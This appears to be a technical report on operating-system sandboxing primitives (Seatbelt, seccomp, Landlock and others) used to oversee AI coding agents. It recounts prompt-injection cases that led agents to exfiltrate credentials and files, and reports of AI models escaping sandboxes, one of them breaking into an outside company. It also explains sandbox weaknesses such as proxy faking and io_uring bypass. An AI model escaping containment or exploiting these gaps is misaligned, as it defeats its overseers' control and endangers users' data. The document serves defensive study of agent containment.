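# Operating system isolation primitives as a foundation for overseeing AI agents

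## What operating system isolation does for agent oversight

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a computer. It reads and edits files, installs packages and runs tests, mostly through shell commands, the typed instructions that developers also use. A shell command can also delete a home folder or upload a private key, so anyone who runs an agent needs a way to limit what it can do. Operating systems had such limits long before agents existed. macOS, Linux and Windows each have mechanisms that restrict what a program can reach, whatever the program tries. Such a mechanism is called an isolation primitive, and a restricted environment that uses one or more of them is called a sandbox.

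The companies that sell agents mostly did not write these primitives. The platform owners, which are Apple for macOS, Microsoft for Windows and a community of kernel developers for Linux, decide whether to keep, document and repair them. An agent's safety therefore depends partly on decisions by people who may have been thinking about browsers or cloud servers.

### From a request to a system call

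*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) defines an agent, following the programmer Simon Willison, as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only produces text, and a separate program on the user's machine, the harness, does everything else.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, including a shell tool that takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. To read a file, the model returns a structured request for the shell tool with a command such as `cat README.md`. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead of another tool request.

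To run the command, the harness starts a new process, a running program with its own memory. A process can do arithmetic by itself, but it can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, processes and the network. Each request to the kernel is a system call, which Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* defines as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Even `cat README.md` needs one call to open the file, another to read it and a third to write the text out. Because everything a command does to the outside world goes through this interface, the kernel can limit a program without any information about its purpose.

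By default, though, the kernel limits an agent's command very little. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the Linux kernel uses a process's user and group IDs to decide what it may access, and a new process receives copies of its parent's IDs. The developer starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts `cat`, so all of them run with the developer's identity. If an agent's command tries to open `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a private key for logging in to servers, the kernel treats the request the same way as one from the developer. Processes on macOS and Windows also inherit the user's identity in this way.

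Isolation primitives rely on the same inheritance. If the harness restricts the first process, every process that the first one starts inherits the restriction. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the examples of `git`, package managers and test runners, all of which run inside the boundary when Codex starts them. This matters because one command can start dozens of processes that neither the user nor the model named.

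### Judging actions and bounding them

One way to oversee an agent is to judge each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could at first read freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

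Most commands really are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate, but also offers better evidence from an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that reviews each command in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands but still let about one in nine through. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for its classifier, but neither point explains why the refusal rate fell so steeply within a session.

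Reviewers, whether human or automated, may also learn little from a command's text about what it will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains. Users make this problem worse by exempting commands from review. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip the prompt, and many of the rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program.

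The other way is to limit what any action can reach. Before the command starts, the harness asks the operating system to restrict the process, and the kernel enforces the restriction for as long as the process runs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a permission decision depends on the command's text, whereas the boundary holds even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. The agent can work inside the boundary without asking for permission, and when Anthropic added an operating system sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. This drop shows that sandboxing makes an agent less tiresome to supervise. Whether it also makes the agent safer depends on the sandbox's actual limits, because very loose limits would reduce prompts just as much.

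A test from February 2026 gives a more direct argument for bounding. A researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had supplied the instruction, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials folder and unknown network addresses would have prevented the theft in every run, because the kernel enforces those limits regardless of who gave the instruction.

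The main limit of bounding is that it does not stop an agent from taking unwise actions within its permissions. An agent with write access to a project can delete failing tests or weaken a password check using only permitted system calls. Permitted network destinations have the same weakness. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account at Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing a destination means allowing everything that can be done there.

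A boundary also protects only against what runs inside it. According to Anthropic, the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands, but the agent's built-in file tools and the add-on programs that supply extra tools run outside it. The user has to switch the sandbox on, and if it cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands anyway (known as failing open) instead of refusing to run them (failing closed). Codex turns its sandbox on by default, although Bolin notes that it doesn't cover add-on tools either. Many people seem to run no sandbox at all. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, and of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from a professional network, a startup community and a university course, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

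In practice, agents combine the two approaches. OpenAI explains that in Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundary and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. This reserves scarce human judgement for decisions at the boundary, where it is most useful. Without that boundary, the user would have to go back to reading every command.

### What the boundary has to withstand

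The model itself can cause harm by misreading a task or pursuing it in a way nobody wanted. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a job. Prasakis cites a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

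Harm can also come from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Wang and Zheng (2026) stress in *Sandlock* that it is dangerous for one agent to hold private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world at the same time, though ordinary tasks often require all three. Telling the model to ignore planted instructions helps somewhat, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies that guidance, and later text can override it.

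Malicious packages are an older danger, and they can do harm even when the model does nothing wrong. A developer's project usually depends on code that strangers have published, and an agent that installs and runs this code does so with the developer's permissions.

Prasakis treats all of these alike, assuming that the agent is an adversary with full control inside the sandbox and that the reason it turned hostile does not matter. This assumption is sensible for isolation because a kernel blocks access to a file on the same grounds in every case. User misuse, which Anthropic lists as a separate risk, fits less well because people who own the machine can usually turn the sandbox off.

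An isolation boundary holds only if some components can be trusted. Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, the program that supervises the sandbox, and the agent's harness, and they exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. Some primitives require an agent's user to rely on the host kernel much more than others do.

### Where the boundary lies

Many sandboxes have a shared kernel, meaning that the confined program uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products, and one of its checks was to request the kernel's version inside each sandbox. An ordinary Linux container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, returned the host's version string. gVisor returned an invented one, and a Firecracker virtual machine returned the version of a separate kernel that it had started. *Tracekit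 Box* (2026) objects that with a shared kernel, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them.

The seven primitives fall on a scale from a filter on the shared kernel to a complete virtual machine.

| Where the boundary lies | Primitive | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a shared kernel | Seatbelt (macOS) | The kernel checks a program's operations against a written profile. |
| Filter on a shared kernel | seccomp (Linux) | The kernel allows or refuses system calls by their number and simple arguments. |
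| Filter on a shared kernel | Landlock (Linux) | A program gives up access to files and network ports outside a list. |
| Filter on a shared kernel | AppContainer (Windows) | The kernel gives a program a separate identity with few rights and checks it at each access. |
| Restricted view of a shared kernel | Namespaces (Linux) | The kernel shows a program its own set of folders, processes and network connections. |
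| Substitute kernel | gVisor | An ordinary program answers most system calls in place of the host kernel. |
| Virtual machine | Firecracker | The program runs on a Linux kernel of its own, in a small virtual machine. |

Only some pairs in the table can fairly be ranked from weak to strong. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than a microVM, a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. But he says the comparison with Seatbelt is hard to settle, because there the kernel itself enforces a specific policy, and the answer depends on the threat one has in mind. Greater separation from the host kernel also takes more resources. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but note that each one has to reserve memory and start an extra kernel.

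### An example policy for `npm install`

A single task, expressed in each primitive in turn, makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an agent is working on a JavaScript project and runs `npm install`. The program npm reads the project's list of dependencies, downloads those packages and the packages they depend on from a public registry, and writes them into a folder named `node_modules`. The example policy has three rules:

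- write only in the project folder;
- read no SSH keys;
- use no network except one package registry.

For years, attackers often exploited this command because packages could include scripts that npm ran automatically during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists the kinds of scripts, including an implicit build step that a package could trigger without declaring a script. Socket, a security vendor, had found attackers using that step. Version 12, which GitHub released in July 2026, runs none of these scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The installation still succeeds when npm skips an unapproved script.

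The new default removes the easiest attack, but a sandbox is still useful. An approved script still runs with all the user's rights. According to npm's documentation, the list of approvals is in `package.json`, which the agent can edit because it is in the project folder. A malicious package also does not need an install script if the agent is about to run the project's tests, because the tests load the package's ordinary code.

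Under the example policy, such code could not plant a command in the user's shell startup file, read the keys, or send anything to the attacker's server. The file and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

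Each rule also requires something different from a primitive. Under the first, an npm installation may fail unless the user moves npm's cache into the project, because npm normally keeps it in the user's home folder. The second is an exception to a broad permission. Programs need to read system libraries and settings from all over the disk, but the policy has to block one folder. A primitive that can only list what it allows can't express that exception directly. The user also has to add this rule, because Anthropic's default in Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read credential files.

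The network rule is harder to enforce because the system call that opens a connection contains a numeric address and a port, but not the registry's name. Addresses change, and unrelated sites can share them. Agents therefore tend to use an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all the sandbox's network traffic must pass through and that allows or refuses each destination by name. The kernel blocks every other route. Anthropic notes that npm and similar tools use the proxy once certain settings point them to it, and that a tool that ignores those settings fails to connect.

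An egress proxy has gaps too. Unless it decrypts the traffic, it has to rely on the destination name the program gives, which can be faked. The registry also accepts uploads, so code with an attacker's account token could publish the project's files as a new package, much as in the Cowork attack. Wang and Zheng also point out that one fixed policy covers both installation, which needs the network, and the tests that follow, which may not. The example policy leaves these weaknesses in place to keep the comparison simple.

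### Four criteria

How much an agent's overseer can rely on an isolation primitive depends on four questions. Because operators have different priorities, Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine their measurements into a single score, and it makes sense to keep the answers to these questions separate too.

Granularity is how finely a primitive can separate what is allowed from what is not. We assess it by writing the example policy in the primitive's own terms and checking which rules it can express exactly, which it makes too broad or too narrow, and which need a helper such as the egress proxy.

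Auditability is how well an outsider can inspect the policy and its enforcement, and reconstruct what the confined program did. Inspection is easier if the enforcing code is public and outsiders can print the rules that apply to a running process. Reconstruction depends on records, such as whether a refused system call leaves a trace that names the program and the file. A primitive can make one of these easy and the other hard. Anthropic published the code of its Claude Code sandbox so that others could check the boundary, but customers found that their security software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine Anthropic used for Cowork.

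A primitive is maintained if people are currently developing, repairing and testing it. The evidence is mostly the dates of the latest release and code changes, and the time between the report of a flaw and its repair. Another sign is continuous fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program malformed input to find crashes. A lack of published flaws means little by itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank one virtual machine engine with no published flaws because it also had no public fuzzing or academic study, so perhaps nobody had looked hard. They also distinguish the engine from the product that contains it, because a quick repair to the engine doesn't help users whose agent ships with an old copy.

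Vendor commitment is what the platform owner has promised outside developers about keeping and supporting the primitive. The evidence is in documents such as a public reference manual, a stated support period, or a deprecation notice, in which the owner warns developers to stop using an interface whether or not it still works. An owner can maintain a primitive without making any such commitment. For example, it may repair the primitive every month because its own software needs it, but have promised nothing to the company whose agent runs on top of it.

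## Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandboxing system built into macOS. A developer writes a list of rules, called a profile, and the kernel checks a program's operations against that list for as long as the program runs. Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt to confine shell commands on macOS, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) and Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. However, Apple has deprecated the command that Codex uses to apply its profile, and has never documented the profile language for outside developers.

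### From a written profile to a kernel check

To run a shell command, Codex writes a profile in memory and passes it to `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`, a program that comes with macOS. `sandbox-exec` applies the profile to itself and then runs the command. It has to do this first because, as *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024) explains, a process can only sandbox itself.

Profiles are written in SBPL, a dialect of the programming language Scheme. A rule consists of an action (`allow` or `deny`), an operation and, optionally, filters that narrow the rule. For example, `(allow file-read* (subpath "/tmp/bar"))` lets a program read the folder `/tmp/bar` and everything below it. A profile can also contain conditions and loops. It can take parameters too, so one profile can serve many projects.

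A system library called libsandbox runs the profile once and compiles the result into bytecode, which the kernel uses instead of the profile's text. The bytecode is a compact list of instructions with a separate starting point for each kind of operation. Each filter instruction tests one fact, such as whether a path lies inside a certain folder, and jumps to one instruction if the test succeeds and to another if it fails. Evaluation ends at an allow or deny instruction.

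The library passes the bytecode to the Sandbox kernel extension, which enforces Seatbelt, and the extension attaches it to the process. The macOS kernel has about 300 hooks, points in its code where it calls a security module to check whether an operation is allowed. Most correspond to a system call or a file operation. When `cat` tries to open a file, the kernel calls the matching hook early in handling the request, with details such as the path. The extension then evaluates two policies: a platform policy that Apple applies to every process on the machine, and the process's own profile. If either denies the operation, the system call normally fails with EPERM ("operation not permitted"), and macOS logs the denial. According to a support engineer's post in Apple's *App Sandbox* forum, the older Unix file permissions produce a different error, EACCES, which helps developers work out what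 blocked them.

Every process that the command starts inherits the profile, and none of them can remove it or add another. An Apple engineer says in *Restricting child process sandbox* that a child process cannot run under a different profile from its parent. This restriction keeps a hostile package from loosening its own limits, but it also interferes with programs that sandbox themselves. Chrome sandboxes itself with Seatbelt, so an agent that runs browser tests inside a sandbox may have to switch Chrome's sandbox off.

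According to Apple's manual page *SANDBOX(7)* (2010), the kernel generally enforces sandbox restrictions only when a process acquires a resource. A program that already has a file open for writing can keep writing to it, regardless of the profile. A harness therefore has to avoid passing open files or connections to the commands it starts.

### The example policy as a profile

The example policy fits in a short profile. Text after a semicolon is a comment.

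```
(version 1)
(allow default)             ; permit whatever the rules below leave alone

; Write only in the project folder
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write*
  (subpath (param "PROJECT"))
  (literal "/dev/null"))    ; programs discard unwanted output here

; Read no SSH keys
(deny file-read* (subpath (param "SSH_DIR")))

; Use no network except the egress proxy on this machine
(deny network*)
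(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:8080"))
```

If the user saves this as `npm.sb`, the following command runs the installation under it:

```
sandbox-exec -f npm.sb -D PROJECT=/Users/ana/shop \
  -D SSH_DIR=/Users/ana/.ssh npm install
```

The `-D` options fill in the two folder names. When two rules conflict, the later one applies, so the profile can refuse all writes and then permit those in the project. The asterisk in `file-write*` makes the rule cover a group of related operations, including creating and deleting files.

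Seatbelt can express the SSH rule exactly, because it can block one folder and leave the rest of the disk readable. The network rule still needs the egress proxy to check the registry's name, and the Seatbelt profile only stops commands from bypassing the proxy.

The same rule also blocks Unix sockets, which programs on one machine use to communicate and which SBPL treats as network traffic. Without this block, a command that the SSH rule stops from reading a key could still log in with it through `ssh-agent`, a background program that holds unlocked keys. Access to the socket of the container program Docker would be worse. Anthropic warns that a command that can reach it effectively has access to the whole machine.

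The weakest line is `(allow default)`. The example policy restricts only files and the network, so the profile permits everything else, including requests to other programs. For example, a command may be able to open an application through launchd, the macOS service that starts programs. That application would be a child process of launchd and would not inherit the profile. Codex starts from `(deny default)`, which refuses everything that no other rule allows.

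A profile of that kind is much harder to get right. In autumn 2026 a developer on Apple's forum ran the official build of Node.js, the program that npm runs on, under a `(deny default)` profile that allowed the Node program, the main system libraries and a work folder. Node crashed before running any JavaScript, and two further sets of permissions did not help. Cursor, another coding agent, had a similar failure on macOS 26. *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)* attributes it to a few hardware details that the zsh shell reads at startup and that the profile did not list.

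### How fine the rules can be

*Sandboxing on macOS* counts about 90 filters in macOS 15. They can match an exact path, a folder, a text pattern or a type of file. For example, a profile can let a program create ordinary files in a folder but not symbolic links, which are files that point to another path.

Codex uses this precision to make `.git` and `.codex` read-only inside the project folder, so the agent cannot rewrite the project's history or change its own configuration. This also makes `git commit` fail inside the sandbox, because it has to write to `.git`. The same technique could protect `package.json`, where npm keeps its list of approved install scripts, but the agent could then no longer use npm to add a dependency to the project.

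Seatbelt can also widen a sandbox while a program runs. A process outside the sandbox issues a token, called a sandbox extension, for a file or folder. The sandboxed process redeems it, and the profile determines what access the process gains. In principle, a harness could use a sandbox extension to grant access to one more folder after asking the user. But Apple does not offer outside developers the functions for issuing and redeeming these tokens, and an ordinary program such as npm contains no code to redeem one.

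By design, SBPL can only allow or refuse operations, so a profile cannot cap a program's memory or limit how much data it sends through the proxy. Very long profiles also fail to compile. *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, a March 2025 bug report by Jade Lovelace of the Lix project, describes software builds whose profiles list very many paths. Some profiles exceeded a limit of 65,535 on the size of a compiled pattern, and others crashed the compiler because a jump in the bytecode was too long. An agent's profile that lists a handful of folders should stay well below both limits.

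In daily use, whether a profile includes every permission a task needs probably matters more than how much the profile language can express. In the forum post *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a Codex user describes transcribing video with a speech model that runs on the Mac's graphics processor. The model could not reach the processor from inside Codex's sandbox, so Codex asked to run the transcription outside it. That worked, but one missing permission had led to the removal of every limit on the command, and the user had to be there to approve it. Claude Code may similarly retry a command outside the sandbox, with the user's permission, if the sandbox made it fail and the settings don't forbid this.

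Without a reference manual, it is hard to know exactly what a profile does. In November 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum whether a rule for a folder that does not exist yet also covers creating it, and whether a ban on forking, the classic Unix way to start a child process, also covers every other way. Another developer wanted to verify all the restrictions on a process before letting it run, but had found nothing in Apple's documentation that would reveal them. Anyone can read a profile that Codex generates, but reading it is not enough to confirm what the kernel enforces.

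Some agent makers test the result instead. The OpenParallax agent's documentation, *sandbox exec*, describes three probes that run inside the sandbox and should all fail: reading `/etc/master.passwd`, writing to `/tmp` and connecting to an outside address. The read probe is a poor test because macOS denies ordinary users access to that file even without a sandbox, but the other two are informative.

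### Four things that people call the macOS sandbox

Arguments about whether Apple has deprecated "the sandbox" often mix up four different things.

| Name | What it is | Apple's position |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel engine | The Sandbox kernel extension, which evaluates every compiled policy | In use throughout macOS, but closed to outsiders' own rules as far as support goes |
| `sandbox-exec` | A command that applies a profile and then runs another program | Deprecated |
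| `sandbox_init` | A function that a program calls to sandbox itself | Deprecated |
| App Sandbox | A ready-made policy that a program switches on through its code signature | Supported, and compulsory in the Mac App Store |

Apple shows no sign of removing the kernel engine. App Sandbox depends on it, and Apple uses it to confine its own services. Gas Town's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026), written for another agent project, found more than 100 profiles among the system files of macOS 15. It also found that `sandbox-exec` still worked on that version without printing a warning.

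The status of the function `sandbox_init` causes the most confusion. Apple's manual pages, *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017) and *SANDBOX_INIT(3)* (2017), mark both the `sandbox-exec` command and the function as deprecated. Both pages direct developers to App Sandbox and recommend a design guide that Apple has since withdrawn. However, a comment in the source code of *octomind 0.26.0*, an AI agent, describes the command as deprecated but the function as stable. In a 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Simon Willison (simonw) first wrote that Apple had deprecated Seatbelt, then agreed with a critic that this applied only to the command.

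Accounts also differ on when Apple deprecated the command. Willison dated the deprecation to 2016, with the release of macOS Sierra. Both manual pages are dated March 9, 2017, when Sierra was still the current version, which may explain why both years circulate. A manual page's date shows only when Apple last revised it, so the notice could be somewhat older, but March 2017 is the date Apple's own document supports.

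In *sandbox-darwin.c*, Janiyan (2026) quotes a compiler warning from Apple's developer tools for macOS 27 that dates the deprecation of `sandbox_init` to macOS 10.8, released in 2012. Developers have therefore been building on a deprecated function for about fourteen years.

### What Apple's engineers say about custom profiles

Apple's support engineers have said many times that Apple does not support custom sandbox profiles. In *sandbox-exec file-write behaves unexpectedly*, an engineer who signs as Quinn told a user to experiment freely but not to ship a product based on the profile format. He said he used a virtual machine for software he did not trust. In *Restricting child process sandbox* he wrote, "We don't support custom sandboxes at all." A reply in *implement entitlement "com.apple.security.files.user-selected.read-only" in sandbox profile* also says that Apple has not documented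 SBPL for outside use.

Quinn's reply to the Lix bug report explains that Apple deprecated everything in `sandbox.h`, the file that declares the public sandbox functions, because a function that takes a profile is useless to outsiders without a supported language to write the profile in. Lovelace had pointed out that all the browsers use the same library. Quinn agreed, but said that Apple's support team regards this as reliance on an implementation detail. He added that Apple's engineers regularly have to choose between improving such details and keeping other companies' products working.

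Another participant in the Hacker News discussion gave a technical reason for Apple's position. A custom profile has to list the files and services that Apple's own libraries use, and those change between versions of macOS. Apple can update its own profiles along with its libraries, but it cannot update Codex's. Even a small omission from a profile can cause a failure, as happened with zsh in Cursor.

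Quinn encouraged the Lix developers to report the bug and said that the sandbox team might change the code to suit them. He did not commit Apple to the change, and Apple offers no firmer promise of help to a company that sells an agent with a custom profile.

### Why agents do not use App Sandbox

App Sandbox is stricter by default than most agent profiles. A program switches it on with an entitlement, a permission written into its code signature. macOS then blocks the program's access to all files except those in a built-in list of system locations and in its container, a private folder. Further entitlements allow access to standard locations, and the program also gains access to any file or folder the user picks in an Open dialog.

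This design suits a word processor better than an agent. The tutorial *Build an Agent Harness* points out that a harness is often just a command-line tool that starts `/bin/bash`, with no signature, entitlements or container. `sandbox-exec` takes a policy and a command, both of which such a tool can supply. *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments* explains that a command-line tool also cannot show an Open dialog, so a separate app has to ask the user for the folder and pass the permission on as a bookmark, a saved record of the user's choice.

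In the Hacker News discussion, Willison asked for an easy, documented way to run a program with limits on its files, memory and network. The user mike_hearn replied that macOS already had most of this. A developer can compile a small launcher that only runs other programs, sign it with the App Sandbox entitlements, and have a supervisor program give it access to the right files through bookmarks.

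Apple's engineers support much of that argument. Quinn told the Lix developers that code other than apps can use App Sandbox and that they should explore it further. He also wrote in a forum post on file permissions that even a built-in program such as `/bin/sh` inherits the sandbox when a sandboxed program starts it. A sandboxed agent's shell commands would therefore be sandboxed too.

The critic also had evidence that custom profiles are risky. He had recently reported a vulnerability in an AI agent whose Seatbelt profile failed to block hidden files in the user's home folder, where SSH keys are stored. App Sandbox blocks those files unless someone opens them, so a signed launcher is safer in this respect than a handwritten profile.

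The launcher does worse on the others. Apple's engineers say that an Open dialog cannot currently grant permission to execute a file. An agent could edit a project the user had selected, but it might be unable to run a test program it had just compiled there. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* offers a workaround, which is to run the code inside the program's own container, but the user would have to keep the project there. Developer tools installed elsewhere also need permissions, and mike_hearn admitted that Homebrew, a popular installer for such tools, would not be straightforward.

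Network access is the biggest problem. The App Sandbox entitlement for outgoing connections covers every destination, so the launcher could not force npm to use the proxy, and a malicious package could send the project's source code anywhere. App Sandbox cannot express the example policy, although the critic is right that it is a supported option and that some agent makers have probably dismissed it too quickly. Willison replied that he had tried hard to solve the problem with Apple's existing tools and documentation and had failed.

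### macOS 27 and Apple's answer for agents

macOS 27, the 2026 version, removed part of the old interface. The documented way to use `sandbox_init` was to pick one of five named profiles, such as one that prohibits all file writes and one that prohibits all operating system services. In August 2026 Sevan Janiyan tried to build OpenSSH, the standard software for remote logins, with the new developer tools. The build failed because Apple had removed the name of the profile that OpenSSH used. The new manual page tells developers not to use any of the named profiles with these tools, and warns that macOS will kill processes that try.

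Agents do not depend on the named profiles, none of which can single out a project folder. Janiyan tested a beta version of macOS 27 with a corrected build and still found the functions that custom profiles need, `sandbox_init` and the private function `sandbox_apply`, which applies a compiled profile. In November a developer who inspected macOS 27.2 found that App Sandbox still used a profile with rules for individual entitlements. The engine and its language are therefore still in macOS 27. `sandbox-exec` probably still works there too, but this is no assurance about the next version.

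The corrected OpenSSH build checks for the named profile and leaves out the sandbox if the profile is missing. Ingo Schwarze, who develops the manual page viewer mandoc, objected to this kind of solution in the same discussion, *sandbox-darwin.c* (Schwarze, 2026). He argued that security code that silently disables itself gives users a false sense of safety, and he removed macOS sandboxing from mandoc. He knew of no replacement available to free software distributed only as source code. Apple had adopted mandoc in 2022 but, as far as Schwarze knew, had not contacted him before dropping the profile.

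Apple now has a solution for agents, but it builds on Endpoint Security rather than Seatbelt. Endpoint Security is an interface for products such as virus scanners. A program subscribes to events, such as every attempt to open a file. For some events, the operation waits while the program decides whether to allow or deny it, and the program must reply before a deadline. Such a program normally needs administrator rights and the user's consent to see all files, because it observes every user on the machine.

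macOS 27 adds a function that creates a restricted version. According to Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)* (2026), the program can authorise only the operations of processes that descend from it, and it needs neither administrator rights nor the user's consent. In *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, an Apple security engineer named agents as the primary use and described the function as a way to create "dynamic sandboxes". Kevin Elliott, a support engineer, gave the reason in *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?*: it is hard to write a fixed sandbox without holes in advance, particularly when each agent needs different limits.

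With this function, a harness could start `npm install`, receive an event when a package's code tries to open an SSH key, and deny access. It could also ask the user first, because another new function lets it extend the deadline for replying. If the harness still does not reply in time, the operation goes ahead or fails, depending on a setting the developer chooses.

The new function does not simply replace Seatbelt. The kernel keeps enforcing a Seatbelt profile without further work by the harness, whereas each of the new function's verdicts depends on a program that the agent's maker has to write and keep running. If that program asks the user about every unusual file, it will bring back the approval prompts that sandboxes were supposed to reduce. The function also covers only descendant processes, so it does not cover an application that launchd opens at an agent's request.

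Apple's development tool, Xcode, also relies on judging commands. An Apple engineer explains in *Agentic Coding and Privacy* that Xcode has a permission system for the command-line tools its coding agents run. It comes with a default list of tools that Apple believes are relatively safe, and the user can change the list.

To use the new function, a program also needs the Endpoint Security entitlement, which developers have to request from Apple, as *Signing a daemon with the Endpoint Security entitlement* shows. OpenAI and Anthropic can presumably obtain it. The requirement is harder to meet for volunteers who publish source code for others to compile, because a signature covers a finished program and each user builds a new one. Lovelace had given a similar reason for rejecting Apple's signed system extensions for Lix, and the new function does not solve that problem.

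## seccomp and Landlock on Linux

Linux has no single equivalent of Seatbelt, so agent makers usually combine two mechanisms: seccomp, which filters system calls by their number and simple arguments, and Landlock, which limits the files and network ports a program can reach. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex used both in November 2025. Landlock kept Codex's writes inside folders the user had approved, and seccomp blocked its network access. Neither mechanism requires root privileges, and the kernel's developers publish documentation for both, which Apple has never done for Seatbelt profiles.

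### What a seccomp filter sees

The kernel offers every program several hundred system calls, and most programs never use many of them. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives this as the reason for filtering. Bugs turn up in system calls as they change, so a program that gives up the calls it doesn't need exposes less of the kernel. Reducing that exposure is a narrower goal than keeping an agent out of a folder, which explains many of seccomp's limits.

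To use seccomp, a harness gives the kernel a filter, a short program written in BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter). BPF is a simple instruction set originally designed for filtering network packets. The kernel runs the filter at the start of each system call the confined process makes. The filter receives the call's number, the processor type, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. It needs the processor type because the same number can refer to different calls. On an ordinary PC, call 41 creates a network socket for a 64-bit program but duplicates a file descriptor for a 32-bit one.

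A filter can compare these numbers and jump forward to another instruction. It cannot loop, remember earlier calls or read the program's memory. It ends by returning a result, and five results matter for agents:

| Result | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Allow | Carries out the call |
| Error | Refuses the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| Kill | Ends the process |
| Log | Carries out the call and records it |
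| Notify | Pauses the call and asks another program what to do |

If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest result. Child processes inherit the filters, and no process can remove one.

An unprivileged process must set the `no_new_privs` flag before it installs a seccomp filter. From then on, programs such as `sudo` no longer gain administrator rights when the process or its children start them, so an agent confined this way cannot use `sudo`. Without this rule, an attacker could run a privileged program under a filter that makes the program's attempt to give up its rights appear to succeed when it hasn't.

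Seccomp filters are precise when a system call's arguments are plain numbers. The address family, socket type and protocol passed to `socket` are all numbers, so a filter can refuse every internet socket while still allowing Unix sockets.

### Why a filter cannot judge a path

A seccomp filter cannot restrict which files a program opens by name. When `cat` opens `README.md`, it calls `openat`, whose second argument is a pointer to the file's name in memory. The filter receives only the address, such as 140722852340240, and cannot read the name stored there. It can check the argument that specifies whether the file is opened for writing, because that is a plain number, but it would have to block writing for all files or none.

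Letting filters read memory would not solve this, because the name can change after the check. Suppose a hostile package runs two threads that share memory. One thread tries to open `/home/ana/shop/index.js`, and a checker reads the name and approves it. Before the kernel reads the name, the other thread overwrites it with `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, and the kernel opens the key. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Even a name that stays the same is unreliable, because it may pass through a symbolic link that the package can redirect.

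The address in a `connect` call is also passed by pointer, so a filter can block `connect` completely but cannot allow connections only to the registry's address.

A filter also checks only requests that arrive as individual system calls. Linux's io_uring interface lets a program queue file and network requests in shared memory for the kernel to carry out. The filter can check the call that submits the queue but not the requests in it, so a filter that blocks network access by refusing `socket` and `connect` must also refuse io_uring.

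### Handing a call to a supervisor

Since 2019, Linux has offered user notification, which gets around the pointer problem. If the filter returns "notify" for a `connect` call, the kernel pauses the calling thread and sends a message to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox. The message contains an identifier, the process's number and the same record the filter received. Unlike the filter, the supervisor is an ordinary program, so it can read the address from the paused process's memory and look it up in a list of any length. It can then make the call fail with an error, supply its own result, or tell the kernel to continue the call.

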